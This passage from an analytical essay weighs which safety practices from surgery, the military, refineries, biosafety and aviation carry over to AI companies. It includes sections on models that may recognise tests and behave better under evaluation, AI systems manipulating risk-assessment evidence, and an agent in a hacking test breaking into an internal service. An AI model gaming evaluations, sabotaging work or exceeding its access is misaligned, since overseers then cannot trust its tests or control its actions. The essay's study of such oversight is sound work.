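| First | Research leads and product managers, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer | The safeguards lead retrains the classifier; the product manager plans the launch | Operators and supervisors, up to the head of the refinery |
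| Second | Risk, legal and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer in charge of the process | The head of security testing refuses a weak retest and reruns 20 attacks before signing | The refinery's process safety group |
| Third | Internal auditors, who report to the board | An auditor later checks that the 20 reruns took place and whether anyone overruled a refusal | The internal audit group in London |

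Schuett would be wary of the choice of second line for Larch. He advises against giving this role to technical safety or ethics teams because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk. This advice was reasonable in 2022 but is less so now that some safety staff have formal duties in release decisions, and Anthropic has internal reviewers and outside evaluators who do parts of the second and third lines' work. A risk officer without technical knowledge would also struggle to tell a good jailbreak test from a bad one.

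One objection is that the model spreads responsibility too thinly. Schuett quotes two of its historians: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is." An engineer may be less careful if a specialist will check the work, and the specialist may assume that an auditor will catch any mistakes. Schuett would therefore give each risk one owner in the first line, and he advises against splitting that responsibility between executives. He would still accept some duplicated checking for catastrophic risks, since a gap would be worse than wasted effort. Duplicated checking works only if each person does the check without relying on the others.

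Critics also doubt that the second line can effectively challenge the first. It may lack the necessary skills, be too close to the people who earn the money, or see only what those people choose to show it. BP's process safety group had a manager and four coordinators, who oversaw the review of up to 2,000 changes a year. The group tracked useful figures, but the plant's targets did not include them.

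Internal audit has a different weakness, because auditors can report a problem but usually cannot stop anything. In March 2004, BP's auditors in London reviewed 35 safety audits from across the company. They found that managers widely tolerated breaches of basic safety rules and leaders often failed to finish the work audits had called for. The executive in charge of refining responded with a drive to make staff obey the rules, which addressed only part of what the auditors had found.

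Schuett replies that such failures come from how companies set up the model and from the people involved. He may be right, but this defence could be used to excuse almost any failure. He also found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. Schuett suggests that the model is hard to study because it has no standard version, an argument he credits to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

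An AI company could give its auditors more influence without letting them control the release. For instance, if a serious audit finding was still open after 60 days, the release software could block the next launch until the board waived the finding in writing. Managers could still accept a finding and decline to pay for the fix, but the board would have to sign off on that decision before the launch.

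## Where comparisons with other organisations fail

The advice drawn from surgery, the military and Texas City assumes that AI companies resemble those organisations in the ways that matter. Whether a practice carries over depends on why it worked. Counting sponges works because surgeons know that a sponge left in a patient is dangerous, so a similar count is little use to people who don't know what to count. Giving one person the duty to stop a test works because people hesitate when several of them share that duty, which also happens at AI companies.

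### Hazards that nobody has listed

Chemists understood well the dangers of the liquid that operators at Texas City mishandled, but evaluators may not know what a new AI model can do. In remarks for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new car might unexpectedly be able to do something dangerous, such as reach supersonic speed.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the proposal behind SaferAI's scoring criteria, gives a more realistic example. Evaluators might find that a model learned too little biology in training to help a weapons maker. If the model can read very long documents, a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, and the old test no longer measures the danger. The paper therefore recommends open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a list of categories.

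A checklist of dangers for a new model can never be complete, but known dangers still need checking. A release gate can include both the checklist and a period of open-ended testing, after which somebody adds any new dangers found to the checklist.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people exaggerate how new AI's problems are. They say that before disasters such as Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people knew about the hazards but did not act on them. OpenAI's cases partly fit this pattern, since a team saw the agents' message board in May and staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. But investigators who work backwards from a disaster nearly always find a warning, and they rarely study warnings that no disaster followed. Kroll and colleagues also decline to consider risks from hypothetical future systems, so their argument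 helps least with abilities nobody has seen yet.

### Models that may recognise a test

A model may behave better during a test than afterwards, whereas a faulty gauge gives the same wrong reading whether or not an inspector is present. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can always make a strong case against sabotage by its models, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Its August Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

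Running more tests doesn't solve this. In the Larch example, 500 failed attacks put the highest plausible success rate at about 0.6 per cent, assuming the model would behave with real users as it had with the testers. If it doesn't, 5,000 attempts would only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves with testers.

The problem is smaller for jailbreak tests, because real attackers send much the same messages as testers. It is larger for tests of whether a model would sabotage its developer's work, because a model that intended to would have a reason to behave well until the test was over.

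Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI developers can likewise compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real use, although a model could learn to distinguish tests from real use without anybody programming it to. A company can still require a model to pass a test before release, but it has to keep checking its behaviour afterwards.

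### Teams that change faster than their training

Soldiers practise common procedures for years, so strangers from different units can usually work together. AI companies have less time to form such habits. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. In 2024, it explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

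In Snook's practical drift, people slowly depart from a stable rule. At an AI company, people can keep following the same rule while the model changes. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on coding work, which may have been sensible until agents in a hacking test became dangerous. A yearly review might reveal drift but could come months after a model gets a new tool. Approvals that expire when such a change occurs, as some of Larch's do, avoid this delay.

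Rehearsal is still worthwhile if staff practise the parts of the job that change slowly. Engineers may replace the shutdown software twice a year, but somebody will still have to wake the right person, find every running copy of the model and confirm that each has stopped. A new employee could practise this in their first week. Because the team lacks years of shared habits, its runbook needs more detail than an experienced military unit's procedures.

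### Orders and contracts

A soldier who refuses a lawful order commits an offence. Managers at an AI company have an employer's authority over their own staff, which is similar enough to military authority for most purposes, but they cannot give orders to the other firms that run or resell the model.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, describes some of the resulting work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had to work with partners that served its models on other platforms to make sure they ran the same classifiers, and it had to decide which customers could have exemptions. The Responsible Scaling Officer's review of major contracts gives the company a chance to write such conditions into them.

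How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can cut off a customer directly. If a partner hosts it, the contract could require the partner to keep logs and suspend access within 15 minutes of a request, but the partner's staff would have to do both. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them.

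Commander's intent works poorly between firms because they may not share a purpose. The captain holding a bridge for refugees wants what the commander wants, but a reseller may mainly want to keep its customers. A contract therefore has to be more specific than a good military order. Legal authority alone would not be enough either, since the air component in Iraq had formal control of the helicopters and nobody exercised it.

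### Signing for work that nobody has read

AI systems now write most of the code at some labs. Suppose an engineer can carefully read 300 lines an hour and a model writes 12,000 lines a day. Reading one day's output would take 40 hours, so the engineer cannot honestly certify that they have reviewed it all.

Refinery managers rely on an inspector instead of checking every weld they approve, which is reasonable if the inspector is competent and independent. An AI company can easily lose that independence by having one copy of a model write the code, a second write the tests and a third review the result, because all three may share a blind spot.

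Anthropic anticipates a more serious version of this problem. It warns in its policy that highly capable AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence. Its August report includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment. Although this adds a reviewer, Claude is not independent of Anthropic.

A signature can still be useful if it records what the person checked. Engineers could read a random sample of the code and plant known faults to test the automated reviewer. If the reviewer finds 45 of 50 planted faults, the signer can estimate that it misses about one in ten faults of that kind. This stops working when no person can understand even the sample, and the signature would then do little more than identify someone to blame.

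### Biosafety levels

American biology laboratories work at four biosafety levels, from basic precautions for harmless microbes to the strictest containment for pathogens such as Ebola. In 2023 Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on these. The original ASL-3 measures included a maximum response time for jailbreaks, but version 2.2 did not.

Anthropic acknowledged from the start that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. It compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below.

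Anthropic gave up its scheme of levels in stages. In October 2024 it stopped using the levels to classify models and kept them only for groups of safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A single level cannot describe a model that is expert at chemistry but poor at working alone. By 2026 Anthropic had found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid", and preferred to specify what a developer should argue about the risk and which attackers the argument should cover.

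Karnofsky gives two further reasons from inside the company. Some staff thought ASL-3 security had to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others had a lower standard in mind. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, which is the incentive Williams and Freund criticised in the old thresholds. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable judgements, although he was assessing his own employer.

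Biologists had already begun to doubt fixed levels. In December 2020, almost three years before Anthropic's policy, the World Health Organization published a new laboratory manual that dropped the biosafety levels and the risk groups for microbes, according to *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021), a notice from the Barcelona university UAB. In a draft of the *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, WHO explains that people had wrongly assumed a microbe's risk group determined the laboratory level they needed. The risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. Human factors, such as poor training, had caused most recent laboratory infections.

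WHO still sorts precautions into core, heightened and maximum measures. *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, from the biosafety association ABSA International, matches the heightened measures to the old biosafety levels 2 and 3 and the maximum measures to level 4. The United States kept its four levels. Even so, the foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* makes risk assessment of each protocol the core principle, because no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

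The comparison with biology is therefore still useful, but it supports a different policy from the one Anthropic first wrote. A model is like a microbe, and each deployment, with its own users, tools and fine-tuning options, is like a laboratory procedure. A safety level can supply default safeguards until a team has assessed a particular deployment. Laboratories that assess each case can draw on a biosafety officer and an independent review committee. Anthropic's "strong argument" for safety also needs independent review, and the company agrees that outside bodies should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

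### The case for borrowing from system safety

Researchers in system safety, the field in which Nancy Leveson studied the Black Hawk shootdown, think AI companies should borrow much more. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers and operators. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's lessons to AI, starting with the point that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Boeing, which argued that a subsystem of its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots had not heard about. An AI company makes a similar mistake if it tests a model in a chat window and then releases it with access to customers' computers.

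Leveson's method for finding such problems is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each process, and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each control action, such as an order to stop, could cause a hazard.
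4. Work out why that might happen.

The third stage considers four ways an action can go wrong. The table applies them to an order to pause OpenAI's hacking test.

| What can go wrong | OpenAI's test in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | On 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop |
| The order itself causes harm | No published case, but a sudden shutdown could erase logs that investigators need |
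| The order comes at the wrong time | On 19 July, responders began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert |
| The pause lasts for the wrong time | On 7 July, tests resumed before anyone knew why the model had broken into an internal service |

The table is easier to complete in hindsight, but an analyst could have listed all four possibilities in May without predicting an attack on Hugging Face.

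Mylius found that AI companies describe workshops, expert discussions and forecasting in their frameworks, but no systematic way of finding hazards. He cites a Google pilot in which two engineers used the hazard analysis method STPA part-time for five months. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The small amount of staff time is encouraging, but the estimate relies on hindsight and concerns the reliability of a service, not attackers or deceptive models.

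In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about STPA and an older method that examines how each component might fail. They concluded that both methods could bring structure to inconsistent risk work but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. The interviews recorded first reactions and concerned social and ethical harms, so they are weak evidence that either method would find catastrophic risks. Kroll and Smart also worked on the study, so it does not independently support their later argument.

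Campos and colleagues want AI companies to borrow numerical limits from aviation and nuclear power. Under their proposal, a regulator or company sets a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10 per cent chance per year that a model enables an attacker to damage critical infrastructure. Evaluators then pair a test score that signals danger with a minimum performance for the safeguards, which follows from the tolerance and the score. If the safeguards fall short, development stops. For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

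The advocates of borrowing disagree about such figures. Dobbe also takes from Leveson the lesson that probabilistic methods cannot guarantee safety. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in 100. If the misses are independent, one attack in a million gets past all three, but if all three miss the same attacks, one in 100 does. Engineers therefore need to know how the safeguards interact before they multiply the probabilities, and STPA may help them find out. Numerical limits are still useful because they make a company state its assumptions, even when the figures are only expert estimates.

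### Normal accidents and high reliability

Safety researchers also disagree about how far any organisation can prevent disasters. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. In these systems, small faults combine in ways operators cannot foresee (interactive complexity), and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene (tight coupling). Adding safety devices can make a system more complex, so Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

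Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. They found constant training, backup staff and equipment, and a willingness to let whoever knew most take decisions in an emergency, regardless of rank. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, emphasised the crews' close attention to small errors and to one another's work. This view became known as high reliability theory.

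In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, but he found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better.

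Both theories are hard to disprove. Perrow's supporters can attribute a decade without accidents to luck, and his opponents can say after an accident that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable. Leveson has criticised both sides for confusing reliability with safety.

Perrow's theory suggests that an AI company should loosen the coupling, for example by isolating test computers, releasing models slowly and delaying an agent's riskier actions, while La Porte's suggests more drills and more staff on call. Aircraft carriers cope with constant turnover because newcomers join a largely stable routine and repeat it many times a day, whereas an AI company's tools and models keep changing. Looser coupling should probably come first, since even a well-drilled team cannot do much if the agents finish before anyone answers the page.

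The table sorts practices from other organisations by how well they transfer to AI companies.

| Practice | Origin | Does it transfer? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person who must stop the work under set conditions | Safety-critical operations | Yes | People hesitate when several of them share the duty |
| Explaining an order back in one's own words | Military | Yes | It exposes misunderstandings in any organisation |
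| Emergency drills | Military, oil industry | Yes | Staff always have to reach the right person and confirm that the model has stopped |
| Safety reviews of budget cuts and reorganisations | Texas City investigation | Yes | Either can leave a safety task without staff or an owner |
| Checklists | Surgery, software | With changes | Add open-ended testing, and repeat checks when the model, tools or users change |
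| Sign-offs | Surgery, software, refineries | With changes | Record what the signer checked, and sample AI-written work |
| Safety levels | Biology laboratories | With changes | Use them as defaults, then assess each deployment |
| Hazard analysis | Aviation, defence | With changes | Repeat it when a model gets new tools or access |
| Numerical risk limits | Aviation, nuclear power | With changes | State the assumptions, and check whether safeguards fail together |
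| Commander's intent | Military | With changes | Use it inside the company, with specific contracts and technical limits for other firms |
| Legal command over other units | Military | No | A developer cannot give orders to firms that host or resell its model |
| Failure rates from long operating records | Aviation, nuclear power | No | AI developers have no such records for catastrophes, and each new model may behave differently |
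| Relying on a passed inspection as evidence of everyday behaviour | Equipment testing | No | A model may recognise the test |
| Habits formed by years of repetition | Military | No | Models and tools change within months |
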